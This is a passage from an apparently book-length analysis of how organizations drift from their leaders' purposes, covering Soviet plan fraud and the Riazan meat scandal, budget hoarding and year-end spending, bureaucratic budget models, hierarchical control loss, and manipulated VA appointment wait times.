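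The campaign was brief and small, with 160 trials by June 1947 in a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. In 1948, courts sent more than 300,000 people to prison for at least six years for stealing state or collective property. The plan-fraud cases soon dwindled, and in December 1947 officials in Kazakhstan, who had seen none since April, asked whether they still had to send reports. But managers hadn't stopped cheating. Party files record further waves of fraud in the last years of Stalin's rule and again in the late 1950s. Harrison argues that these were waves of crime and not just of policing, because the average fraud grew larger when cases became more common, whereas a crackdown should have brought in more minor cases.

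Outside such campaigns, the party treated plan fraud mildly. In four out of five substantiated cases, the penalty was no worse than a transfer to another post. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the punishment and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method they used. A director who lied near the end of a bad month therefore ran a small risk of a reprimand to avoid the almost certain loss of a bonus.

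Superiors had several reasons to protect a dishonest manager:

- Their own records depended on the false figures. In Cheliabinsk, provincial party leaders defended the officials who had accepted the unfinished apartment blocks.
- They often couldn't tell why a manager had broken the rules. Almost everyone had to break some to meet the plan, so the offender might be a loyal official doing what the state wanted.
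- Capable managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned during the mass arrests of the 1930s what it cost to destroy them. The party could be as forgiving toward loyal members as the state was toward factories that overspent.
- Sometimes the quota was impossible. Lowering it would have been the honest solution, but a leader would have had to admit a mistake.

A superior could also keep evidence of a subordinate's wrongdoing in reserve to make him easier to control. People who reported fraud got much less protection. They were usually accusing colleagues or immediate superiors, who were well placed to retaliate, and Moscow knew about the retaliation.

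### The Riazan meat campaign

The best-documented fraud began with a goal that hardly any Soviet citizen would have opposed. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which required raising meat deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. He chose Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, to lead the campaign because it had supposedly tripled its milk yields in five years. Gorlizki (2013) reports in *Scandal in Riazan* that local officials later traced the region's cheating to those milk campaigns, so Khrushchev had picked his model region partly because of false figures.

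The Riazan region delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000 tons. On December 30, a regional party conference pledged to deliver 75,000. Three days later, one of Khrushchev's trusted agents arrived and asked, purportedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. The regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed, and *Pravda*, the party's national newspaper, put the pledge on its front page. Khrushchev visited in February to praise the pledge.

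By October the region didn't have enough cattle. Larionov called in the party secretaries of the districts and asked his most reliable supporters first whether they would meet their quotas. They said yes, and the rest followed. One of those present recalled that nobody asked how they would do it. A special commission then telephoned districts before dawn to demand more meat, and officials joked grimly that if they failed they would hang from hooks in the ceiling of Larionov's office. On December 16, 1959, Riazan announced that it had delivered the full 150,000 tons.

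A commission from Moscow later worked out where the figure had come from:

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat that Riazan really supplied | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow's shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Meat that cooperatives sold back to farms, which submitted it again | 16,800 |

The purchases were legal, but they cost 237 million rubles and gave the country no more meat. Leaving thin cattle on the farms was also legal, at first up to 10,000 tons. According to one of Larionov's deputies, Khrushchev approved the increase to 31,200 tons. Farms abused the permission by counting some cattle twice and inventing others. Reselling meat so that it could be counted again was fraud. It required false receipts and the cooperation of farms, shops, purchasing agencies and accountants, and Gorlizki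 thinks the official estimate of its extent is too low.

Moscow had several chances to discover the deception. In spring 1959 inspectors from the Ministry of Agriculture found deception on 11 state farms, and investigators then found faked receipts at the meat-processing plant. Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow, and the investigation stopped. In October a senior statistician grew suspicious when Riazan reported about 26,000 tons in under ten days. He sent two officials to check, but Larionov successfully demanded their recall. In April 1960 a local purchasing official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev describing the circular sales and asking where the meat was. His district's party secretary organized a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced him, and collected more than 60 signatures from people who said he was lying. Moscow also received a convincing warning about another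 district, but some 60 local officials and farm leaders there signed a letter calling it slander. Averkii Aristov, who in effect ran the party's bureau for the Russian republic, later asked how he could have doubted so many comrades, and admitted that he had trusted Larionov.

Larionov had meanwhile pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. That summer he was drinking heavily, and reports of the fraud became too numerous to suppress. According to Gorlizki, he killed himself on September 22, 1960, the day before he was due to lose his post. Harrison's shorter account puts his death after the scandal became public in January 1961. The region's collective farms were left with almost 350 million rubles of debt.

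The official response was partly dishonest too. At a closed meeting in December 1960, Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then known, said that Riazan had delivered 60,000 tons. A week later Aristov sent regional party leaders an account that claimed about 100,000, which protected Khrushchev's reputation. The party expelled five leading Riazan officials, but nobody faced criminal charges. However, Khrushchev ordered investigations elsewhere, which led to the largest purge of regional party leaders after Stalin's death. In May 1961 the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's colleagues cited the affair against him when they removed him in 1964.

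Harrison argues that the lies may have done less damage than honest fulfillment would have. To deliver 150,000 tons of real meat, Larionov would have had to slaughter even more of the region's livestock, leaving less meat for later years. This argument is convincing if the target was fixed, but the false reports helped keep the target in place by persuading Khrushchev and other regions that it could be met.

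The Kirov region, Riazan's rival in the campaign, committed much less of the riskiest kind of fraud. In 1959 it delivered about 97,000 tons, of which it had bought 37,000 from local people. Cattle left to fatten made up 3,100 tons, and false receipts less than 1,000. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as harsh as Larionov and just as obsessed with the competition. But he constantly dismissed his subordinates, replacing 42 district party secretaries between 1956 and 1959. Of 18 district secretaries close to Larionov in 1956, 15 still had their jobs in 1960. Gorlizki concludes that officials in Riazan, unlike those in Kirov, trusted one another enough to lie together.

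A comparison of two regions can't rule out other explanations, but it suggests that trust can help people deceive a leader as well as protect an organization's purpose. Pcheliakov's methods weren't a good alternative, since they made honest officials miserable and still produced an impossible pledge of 180,000 tons for 1960. One of his colleagues said the region would have missed it even if it had slaughtered all its cattle.

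### What the leaders changed and what they kept

Khrushchev wanted meat, not just a figure. Kometchikov's *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, which describes a similar campaign in another region, reports that he told a meeting in May 1957 that the party couldn't win people over on this question without something real to offer, such as meat, milk and butter. But he had also staked his reputation on Riazan's success, so he had a reason to defend the figures once they turned out to be false. Although he was an aligned leader when the campaign began, this makes him a less clear example of one by the end.

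Soviet leaders knew from at least 1946 that managers falsified results, and they could punish them severely. They also tried to improve the targets. Kosygin's 1965 reform replaced the target for gross output with one for the volume of goods sold, so that a factory could no longer fulfill its plan with products that nobody would take. It also added profit targets, reduced the four labor targets to one and promised more stable plans. These were sensible responses to the distortions Kosygin had described.

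But factories still received quotas from above, so managers still had reason to seek easy ones and to report that they had met them. Interviews with emigrants in the 1980s found that small-scale fraud remained common. In 1989 a Soviet statistical official described *pripiski* as "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring, and said that enforcement was weaker against more important suspects. Harrison has no archival data for those years that could show whether the reform reduced fraud. But leaders kept judging managers by the plan, and it's hard to see how they could have stopped without giving up central planning.

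The Soviet Union may be a poor model for other organizations because it combined terror, chronic shortages and an absence of markets. Fear made it harder to admit failure. But Stalin had died before the Riazan campaign, and a manager who missed the plan usually lost a bonus or got a reprimand, as managers elsewhere do. Accounting fraud also occurs in market economies. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which such fraud had affected 6.6 percent of firms where senior executives' pay didn't depend on performance, 10.5 percent where performance determined up to half of their pay, and 15.5 percent where it determined more. Those firms may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that performance-based pay caused the fraud.

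A stronger objection is that the Soviet economy had shortages and lacked markets. In a market, a firm that pays for 100 tons of steel and receives 70 can normally complain, sue or buy from someone else. Soviet buyers signed for missing goods largely because they depended on the same supplier next month, so false reports could last longer there than in most markets. But units inside an ordinary organization often can't choose their suppliers either. A hospital ward that has to use the hospital's own laboratory may also decide it's safer not to complain.

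## Units that accumulate budgets, staff and supplies

A Soviet factory had to meet its plan even if its steel arrived 30 tons short, so a prudent director kept spare materials, machines and workers that the planners didn't know about. The factory held more than its official task required, though the director may not have wanted to run a bigger factory.

### Spare steel and spare workers

Berliner called a factory's hidden reserves its "safety factor." Harrison describes a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan in 1952 with machines it wasn't supposed to have, and a building-materials factory near Moscow that hired more workers than its plan allowed. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan planted undeclared land, which also made its yields look better. Harrison suggests that few such cases reached the party's investigators because the reserves usually worked. Those that did came to light because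 an insider reported the manager for something else, such as corruption or nepotism.

Separate reserves tie up more supplies than a shared reserve that gives the same protection. Suppose each of ten factories keeps 20 tons of spare steel and has bad months independently of the others. A shared reserve of about 63 tons (20 × √10) would protect them roughly as well as the 200 tons they hold separately. But directors would have to trust the planners to release the steel when they needed it, and planners who learned of idle stocks tended to put them to use. Hoarding also made steel scarcer for everyone else, which gave other directors more reason to hoard. A leader who confiscated the stocks without making deliveries more reliable would not have removed the directors' reason for hoarding.

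### Officials who make work for one another

In his satirical essay "Parkinson's Law" (1955), the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson described how an office can grow without any shortage. An official who feels overworked could share the job with a colleague, but the colleague would become a rival for promotion. The official asks for two assistants instead, so that neither can claim to do the whole job. When one assistant complains of overwork, both get two assistants of their own. Seven people now do what one did before, and they are all busy reading and correcting one another's drafts.

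Parkinson backed the joke with figures from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships fell from 62 to 20, while the number of officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Figures for two dates in one department prove little, especially since the navy was also adopting aircraft and more complicated equipment. But managers do have an incentive to add staff wherever their grade and pay depend on how many people they supervise, and a manager who finds a way to do the work with half the staff risks a demotion.

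### Spending the money before it expires

Much better evidence supports Kerr's example of leaders who hope for thrift but base next year's budget on this year's spending. Most American federal agencies must commit their day-to-day program funds by September 30, the end of the fiscal year, or lose them. Officials can't predict what they will need, so they sensibly hold some money back. If no emergency comes, they have a few weeks to spend this reserve, and even a mediocre purchase is worth more to the agency than returning the money. They may also worry that Congress will take leftover funds as a sign that the agency needs less.

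Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of the spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, and nearly every major agency had a surge. A former procurement officer on the West Coast remembered getting a call at 9 p.m. every September 30, just after the fiscal year had ended in the East. The caller wanted to know whether he could use any money in the three hours he had left.

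A surge isn't necessarily wasteful, since an agency can prepare a list of useful purchases. To judge quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the government's ratings of 686 major information technology projects with a total planned cost of $130 billion. The ratings combined cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), which reports results from the published version of the study, projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had at least 2.3 times higher odds of a lower score. About 26 percent of them got one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3 percent of other projects.

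Large failures seem to explain part of this gap. In the 2013 version, with projects weighted equally regardless of cost, 10.6 percent of last-week projects scored below the middle category, compared with 5.7 percent of the rest. The difference came from the information officers' judgments, not from the cost or schedule ratings. Liebman and Mahoney checked whether these officers were marking down projects they remembered from the September rush, but the results were similar for officers who had joined the agency more recently. The fall in quality also appeared when they compared projects from the same office, so it does not seem to come from a few weak purchasing offices that left everything until the end.

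*Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018) found no such decline. Among 208 technology projects from fiscal years 2014 to 2017, those that began in September, the last month of the fiscal year, had slightly better ratings from information officers, averaging 4.11 out of 5 against 3.90 for the rest. This is weaker evidence than the earlier study's because it rests on simple correlations and counts the whole of September, which mixes the final rush with several calmer weeks. But the paper also raises a reasonable doubt about the ratings, since federal auditors had reviewed 25 Defense Department programs and concluded that the officers understated the risk in 19 of them.

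Research from other countries supports the finding. In *December Fever in Public Finance*, Eichenauer compared payments to the World Bank by 27 wealthy countries whose fiscal years end on different dates, and concluded that the end of the fiscal year itself causes the spikes in payments. In *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, Klymak and Baumann (2022) estimated that suppliers earned margins about 7.5 percent higher at the end of the year on Ukrainian tenders with little competition.

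The practice continues. According to Open the Books' *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners*, the Pentagon spent $93.4 billion on grants and contracts in September 2025, including $50.1 billion in the last five working days. Open the Books campaigns against government waste, and its account highlights lobster tails and a grand piano. Khurshudyan's CNN report, *‘Use it or lose it’*, gives some less scandalous explanations. The lobster was probably for troops on long deployments, and the Pentagon had only stopgap funding for much of the year, which probably restricted its earlier spending. Defense contracts also reached a record $521 billion for the fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026).

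This is good evidence that units defend the budgets they have, but it doesn't show that they try to enlarge them. It also points to a fairly cheap remedy, which is to let units keep some of their unspent money. The Justice Department may carry over up to 4 percent of its annual funds for technology and related projects. NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* reports that the department made 3.4 percent of its technology purchases in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 9.3 percent of its other purchases. The quality of its technology projects didn't fall in that week either, though there was only one project to judge by.

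Liebman and Mahoney estimate that if every agency could carry unspent money over to the next year, Congress could get the same value for 87 cents on the dollar. The estimate assumes that Congress doesn't cut an agency's next budget by the amount it saved. If agencies expect that cut, they will keep spending whatever is left in September, when the fiscal year ends. Soviet planners faced the same problem with the ratchet effect.

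### Overspenders who expect a rescue

Some units don't fear losing money because they expect someone to cover their losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation a soft budget constraint. In *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems* (1979), he argued that a firm's demand becomes almost insatiable when the state covers its losses nearly automatically. He saw this especially in "investment hunger," socialist firms' constant demand for new plant and equipment.

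Suppose a factory wants to spend 100 million rubles on a project that has a 40 percent chance of bringing in 150 million and otherwise brings in nothing. On average it loses 40 million:

0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40.

If the state covers the loss whenever the project fails, the factory expects to gain 0.4 × 50 = 20 million, so its managers will ask for the money. They may also believe in the project, since people seldom examine a plan very critically when its failure costs them nothing. If all firms behave this way, they use up whatever materials and labor are available. The resulting shortages give every director another reason to hoard.

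A leader who cares about the purpose may find it especially hard to refuse more money to a project that has overspent. For example, a half-built hospital might have used up its budget and need another $40 million to open. If the finished hospital would be worth $60 million to patients, the leader should pay, even if the total cost will be far more than $60 million. The builders can predict this, so they have little reason to keep the original estimate realistic. Refusing would discourage future builders from underestimating, but it would leave today's patients without a hospital.

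Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, rejects attempts to limit the concept to loss-making socialist firms. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* disputes his explanation of the socialist case and attributes soft budgets to competition among firms that couldn't keep profits. On this account, the people who controlled state property could turn that control into money as long as goods were scarce. If so, a leader who only stopped rescuing failing firms would leave much of the problem in place.

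### A bureau that alone knows its costs

The best-known theory of accumulation comes from Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), which assumes that the head of a bureau wants the largest total budget that will cover the cost of the promised work. The theory doesn't depend on shortages, expiring funds or rescues. Niskanen developed it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He argued that salary, reputation, power and ease of management all rise with the budget, as does the ability to make changes in the public interest. The model is therefore meant to fit idealists as well as careerists, and Niskanen remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets.

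The bureau's power comes from offering the legislature a whole program for a whole budget, instead of setting a price per unit and letting the legislature decide how much to buy, as a shop would. If only the bureau knows what the work costs, legislators can't tell that a smaller program would be a better buy, and they may accept any offer that leaves them no worse off than having no program.

Suppose an agency inspects restaurants. The value of one more inspection is 200 − Q dollars, where Q is the number already carried out, so the total value is 200Q − Q²/2. Each inspection costs $120. The efficient number is 80, because the next inspection is then worth exactly what it costs. The agency instead expands until total value equals total cost:

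200Q − Q²/2 = 120Q, so Q = 160.

| Inspections | Value of one more | Total value | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $120 | $12,800 | $9,600 | $3,200 |
| 120 | $80 | $16,800 | $14,400 | $2,400 |
| 160 | $40 | $19,200 | $19,200 | $0 |

The agency carries out twice as many inspections as it should, and the public gains nothing overall from having it. An auditor would still find no waste, because each inspection does cost $120. In Niskanen's own example, where the cost per unit rises with output, a competitive industry produces 100 units and a bureau produces 166.7.

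If each inspection costs only $60, the agency stops at 200 because more would have no value to the legislature. It then gets $20,000 for work that costs $12,000, and has no reason to find out or reveal the lower figure.

### Do officials get, or even want, larger budgets?

The result depends heavily on the legislature's weakness. Miller and Moe analyzed the bargaining in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* and found that even a bureau that wants the largest possible budget need not produce too much. In the restaurant example, suppose legislators keep their own valuation secret, ask the agency for a price per inspection and then decide how many to buy. At a price of p they buy 200 − p inspections, so the agency's budget is p(200 − p). This is largest at $100, but $100 wouldn't cover the agency's costs. The best it can do is charge the true cost of $120, and the legislature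 buys the efficient 80. The method works less well if inspections cost $60, because the agency would still charge $100.

According to *Bureaucrats and politicians*, adambrown.info's notes on this literature, Niskanen later came to think that officials instead maximize the discretionary budget, the gap between what a bureau receives and what its work costs. In the example, the agency would then carry out 80 inspections, ask for $12,800 and keep $3,200 for other uses. It would have accumulated money it didn't need, but an observer looking for an oversized program wouldn't find one.

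In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1985) criticized the economic models of Niskanen and Anthony Downs, and doubted that senior officials want larger budgets. Much of a ministry's budget may consist of pensions or grants that it passes on to others, and a bigger pension bill doesn't make a senior official's life any better. Senior officials also have to work to win more staff, while many of the new jobs and promotions go to people below them. Dunleavy argued that rather than enlarge their bureau, they prefer to shape it into a small office that advises ministers on policy, and are happy to hand routine work to someone else. If he is right, a leader should worry less about units that grow too large than about units that shed dull but necessary tasks.

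The evidence on Niskanen's theory is mixed. The studies in Blais and Dion's *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) examined budget outcomes, public-sector unions, officials' votes and political attitudes, and how officials fared under conservative governments. These subjects concern different parts of the theory, since an official may vote for a party that favors public spending without winning a larger budget. McGuire's *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) compared existing research with the model's predictions about demand for public services and demand for public employees, and found support for neither set.

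Surveys show that many officials don't want growth. Government Executive (2002) reported that fewer than 10 percent of senior federal executives wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with 47 percent of the public. An official can favor thrift in general and still want more for their own office, so surveys about officials' own agencies are a better test. *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) used eight surveys of the heads of American state agencies, conducted between 1964 and 1998, and found that a substantial proportion wanted no expansion of their own agency's programs and spending.

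Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, extended this work to 2008 with responses from about 9,500 administrators. They caution that an administrator's private preference may differ from the budget the agency requests. An agency head who wants no growth may still ask for 10 percent more because legislators usually cut the request. Governors, client groups, budget rules and the state's finances all influenced whether administrators wanted to hold spending down.

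### Organizations that outlive or trade away their purpose

Survival can become a goal even when an organization isn't growing. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats. These parties wanted to transform society, which required paid officials, newspapers and funds. A worker who had become a party editor could not easily go back to the factory. Leaders grew wary of any action that might provoke the government into destroying what they had built, and Michels concluded that the organization had turned from a means into an end.

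The leaders had more reason to be cautious than this suggests. German law had banned the party's organizations from 1878 to 1890, and the party could not transform society if the police shut it down. Michels was also a disappointed former member, not a neutral judge. His evidence shows that leaders protected the party, but it is less clear that they would have achieved more by risking it.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes an agency that gave up part of its purpose to gain allies. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. To win local support, the TVA ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organization of mostly better-off farmers. These allies helped protect the TVA but gained influence over its policies. The TVA came to oppose other federal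 agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers, and it reduced the amount of public land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this process cooptation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its decision-making to avert a threat. The TVA's leaders may have needed the bargain to save the electricity program, but they seem not to have anticipated how much of the farm program they would lose.

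The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which David Sills studied in *The Volunteers* (1957), had the opposite problem because it succeeded against polio. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, and its March of Dimes campaigns paid for much of the work behind the Salk vaccine, which came into use in 1955. The foundation still had thousands of local volunteers who valued the organization and knew how to raise money. Sills expected it to find another cause, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects.

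It's hard to see much harm in this. Donors knew about the new cause and could stop giving, and starting another national charity from nothing would have been slow and expensive. An effort to exaggerate the remaining threat from polio to keep the money coming would have been a better sign of displacement. Michels, Selznick and Sills each chose one kind of organization that had survived, so their books don't show how many others closed when their work was done.

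### How leaders have limited accumulation

The evidence that units accumulate resources is weaker than the evidence that they pursue proxies. In Chicago, researchers could give a class a second exam and see whether its gains were real. To show that an agency has too many staff, a researcher has to know how few it needs, and the agency usually controls that information. Niskanen acknowledged that an analyst may not be able to work out a bureau's minimum costs from its budget and output. Researchers have documented particular habits fairly well, such as hiding reserves and spending expiring money, but they haven't shown that units have a general drive to grow.

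Niskanen suggested letting bureaus compete for one another's work. He complained that reformers who merge similar agencies to avoid duplication reduce competition, because the legislature then has no other agency to turn to. He also proposed paying a bureau's top staff more when they deliver the same output on a smaller budget. Without better measures of output than most agencies have, this would recreate the multitask problem. For example, the head of the restaurant agency could earn the bonus by making each inspection shorter.

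Leaders can sometimes close a unit altogether. In 1977 the economist Alfred Kahn became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes. He believed passengers would be better off if airlines competed, and he used the job to argue for removing most of the board's powers. Congress agreed in 1978 and passed a law that set a closing date, and the board shut down at the end of 1984. Kahn was willing to lose the organization to serve its purpose, but he couldn't have abolished it by himself. Because of the law, the board's staff and the airlines that had benefited from regulation couldn't simply wait for a more sympathetic chairman.

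## What a leader cannot see or enforce

Alfred Kahn could serve his purpose by closing his organization. Most leaders need theirs to keep working, so they have to act through people they can't watch and rely on the same people to report the results. Even if a leader has perfect intentions, subordinates may distort instructions as they pass them down and leave out bad news when they report back.

### How intent weakens from level to level

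Control loss is the weakening of a leader's intent as instructions and reports pass through a hierarchy. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each subordinate carries out only a fixed fraction of what the immediate superior intends. If the fraction is 90 percent and five links separate the leader from the people who do the work, the share that survives is

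0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent.

If reports lose a tenth of their accuracy at each link on the way back up, only about 35 percent survives the round trip.

A large organization can still achieve more than a small one. If every manager has five subordinates, five links lead to 3,125 workers, who do the useful work of about 1,845. Adding a sixth link brings the number of workers to 15,625, who do the useful work of about 8,300. Total output rises, but a larger share of each worker's wage is wasted, and the organization has to pay another layer of managers. Williamson used this to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

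The calculation assumes that losses at different links are independent, that they multiply and that nobody corrects them. Real losses may violate these assumptions. Suppose the head of a hospital network tells clinics to see patients promptly and to take extra time with those who are confused. If the first manager drops the second half of the instruction, the managers below can't drop it again, so it is lost only once. A leader who visits clinics and restores half of what each link loses would keep 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. The 59 percent figure therefore illustrates how small losses can add up, and is not an estimate for any real organization.

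van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are more pessimistic. They let the quality of communication change over time and simulated the results. They conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable for good, even in a stable environment. But they reach the same conclusion about organizations without a hierarchy, so a leader couldn't escape the problem by removing levels. A simulation can make such a conjecture plausible, but it can't show that real organizations must fail.

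Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that loss of control depends on how the organization supervises people. Suppose a worker gains the equivalent of $10 from a day of slacking and loses $200 if caught. If a supervisor checks on one day in ten, chosen at random, a day of slacking costs the worker $20 on average, so the worker works every day. A worker who knows which day the supervisor will come can slack on the other nine. Calvo and Wellisz found that the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size when employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but that loss of control may limit it when they can.

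Surprise checks work only if the supervisor can recognize bad work and reports it honestly. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) found that a firm's inefficiency varies with the length of its managerial hierarchy, and that the cost of running the hierarchy limits the firm's size.

### Whoever has the information often decides

Leaders can overrule subordinates, but they need to know enough to do it well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A president has formal authority over the whole executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions. An uninformed leader usually approves what a better-informed subordinate proposes, because an alternative chosen without that information could easily be worse.

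A leader who tries to fix this by learning more can make subordinates less useful. Suppose the head of a hospital network and a local manager both look for a good project. The head's favorite is worth 100 to the network, and the manager's is worth 80 on average because the head and the manager only partly agree. If the head has found their favorite, the network carries it out. Otherwise it carries out whatever the manager has found, or nothing if the manager has found nothing.

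Searching is hard work, and the manager's search is wasted whenever the head already knows the answer. If E is the chance that the head is informed, suppose the manager's chance of finding a project is 1 − E. The network can then expect

100E + 80(1 − E)².

| Chance that the head is informed | Chance that the manager finds a project | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 |
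| 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 |

Even without counting the value of the head's time, a head who understands half the projects does worse than one who understands none. The head has to understand more than three quarters of them to do better. This result depends on how closely the head and the manager agree. If the manager's favorite project were worth only 40 to the network, any amount of checking would help.

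A leader can't solve this just by promising not to interfere, because a leader who knows better will be tempted to step in. Aghion and Tirole argue that having too many subordinates makes the promise believable, and that the best organizations therefore always overload their leaders to some extent. A hobby such as golf wouldn't make it believable, because the leader could skip it. But an overloaded leader approves many bad projects. Leaders can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

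A leader's right to overrule subordinates can also reduce what they tell the leader. In the model, if their aims differ enough from the leader's, subordinates share less with a leader who has formal authority than with one who has given it up, because a better-informed leader is more likely to overrule them.

Leaders still have reason to check for misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better.

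### Supervisors and officials who keep news from the top

A leader with too little time can hire supervisors to do the checking. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models what happens when a supervisor sides with the workers. A worker's output depends on effort and on how easy the conditions are, but the leader sees only the output. When conditions are easy, the worker wants the leader to think they are hard, to get the same pay for less effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions, and can hide it but can't forge it.

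Suppose hiding the proof is worth $100 to the worker, who offers the supervisor favors in return. Favors are an inefficient form of payment, so $100 spent on them is worth only $60 to the supervisor. The leader can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least $60 for the proof. The leader can also change the worker's contract so that the worker gains less from hiding the proof, but this usually weakens the worker's incentives. Under the best contract in Tirole's model, nobody colludes, but the leader is still worse off than if collusion were impossible. Tirole assumes that the worker and the supervisor will keep a bargain that no court would enforce. They are more likely to do so if they work together for years.

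Often no bribe is necessary. The Soviet officials who protected dishonest directors needed the same false figures for their own reports.

Merton described officials who withhold information from a new chief when they think the chief doesn't respect their status, and who let the chief take the blame for the resulting mistakes. Subordinates can also mislead a leader without hiding any particular fact, since a chief who tries to control everything may receive more documents than anyone could sign, let alone read. These are anecdotes, but they show why demanding more reports is a poor answer to missing information. The chief needs someone who knows which documents matter, and that person is often one of the officials who sent them.

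### The veterans' waiting lists

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In 2010 it was trying to give patients appointments within 30 days. For returning patients, it counted the 30 days from the "desired date," the day the patient or doctor wanted the visit. Clerks typed this date into the scheduling system, so they could also change it.

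Headquarters knew that staff were manipulating the figures. Schoenhard (2010), in *Inappropriate Scheduling Practices*, ordered the directors of VHA's regional networks to find and eliminate what he called "gaming strategies." As VHA's deputy under secretary for operations, he attached a long list, which included these:

- Clerks looked up the next free appointment, left the program and then entered that date as the one the patient wanted. The recorded wait was zero.
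- Clinics made appointments without telling new patients. When the patients failed to appear, staff booked them again and the clock restarted.
- Staff reserved appointments for a fictitious "test patient" and later gave them to real patients.
- Clinics canceled patients who hadn't arrived 15 minutes early, which kept them out of the count of missed appointments.

The list also explained how to detect most of these tricks, for instance by comparing the desired date with the doctor's notes or by phoning a sample of patients. Schoenhard warned that staff might have invented others since 2008 and wrote that "these practices will not be tolerated."

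In 2011 senior officials tightened the target to 14 days and based bonuses on meeting it, according to Medical Xpress (2014). VA's health budgets were growing, but an official told Stars and Stripes (*Did leadership by bold goals spark VA wait time crisis*) that the department had set aside no money specifically for shortening waits. The official conceded that this was a mistake and said people had simply thought bold goals were good for an agency.

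In 2014 whistleblowers' complaints about the VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, became a national scandal. Inspectors from the VA Office of Inspector General compared the hospital's figures with their own estimates of when patients had first asked for care. They published the results in *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) and, three months later, in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

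| Measure of primary care in Phoenix | Reported | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 sampled new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of those patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | about 84% |
| Appointments within 7 days of the desired date, June–August 2013 | 86% | about 59% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | about 16% |

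At least a quarter of the 226 patients had received other care while they waited, for example in the emergency room. But the sample covered only people who eventually got an appointment. Inspectors found over 3,500 more veterans who were waiting but weren't on the official list. Many of their requests were on printouts, which some clerks kept in their desks for weeks.

Schoenhard had forbidden much of this four years earlier. Inspectors asked 40 schedulers and supervisors about the desired date, and 30 said they based it on when an appointment was available. Inspectors were investigating 93 sites by August 2014 and found that manipulation was common throughout VHA. In Phoenix, they reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that poor or late care had caused the deaths.

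### How much did the secretary know?

Eric Shinseki, a retired general and wounded veteran, ran the VA from 2009 until he resigned over the scandal in May 2014. Obama (2014), in *Remarks on the Resignation of Eric K. Shinseki*, called his commitment to veterans "unquestioned" and said Shinseki was deeply disappointed that "bad news did not get to him." In comments CNN (2014) broadcast that morning, Shinseki said he had been "too trusting of some" and had accepted misleading reports on waiting times.

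A president's tribute to a departing colleague is weak evidence of the colleague's aims, but Shinseki also asked the inspectors to widen their review and ordered a national audit that was likely to embarrass him. He was under heavy public pressure, so these actions aren't conclusive, but they make him look more like an aligned leader than like someone who wanted only the figures.

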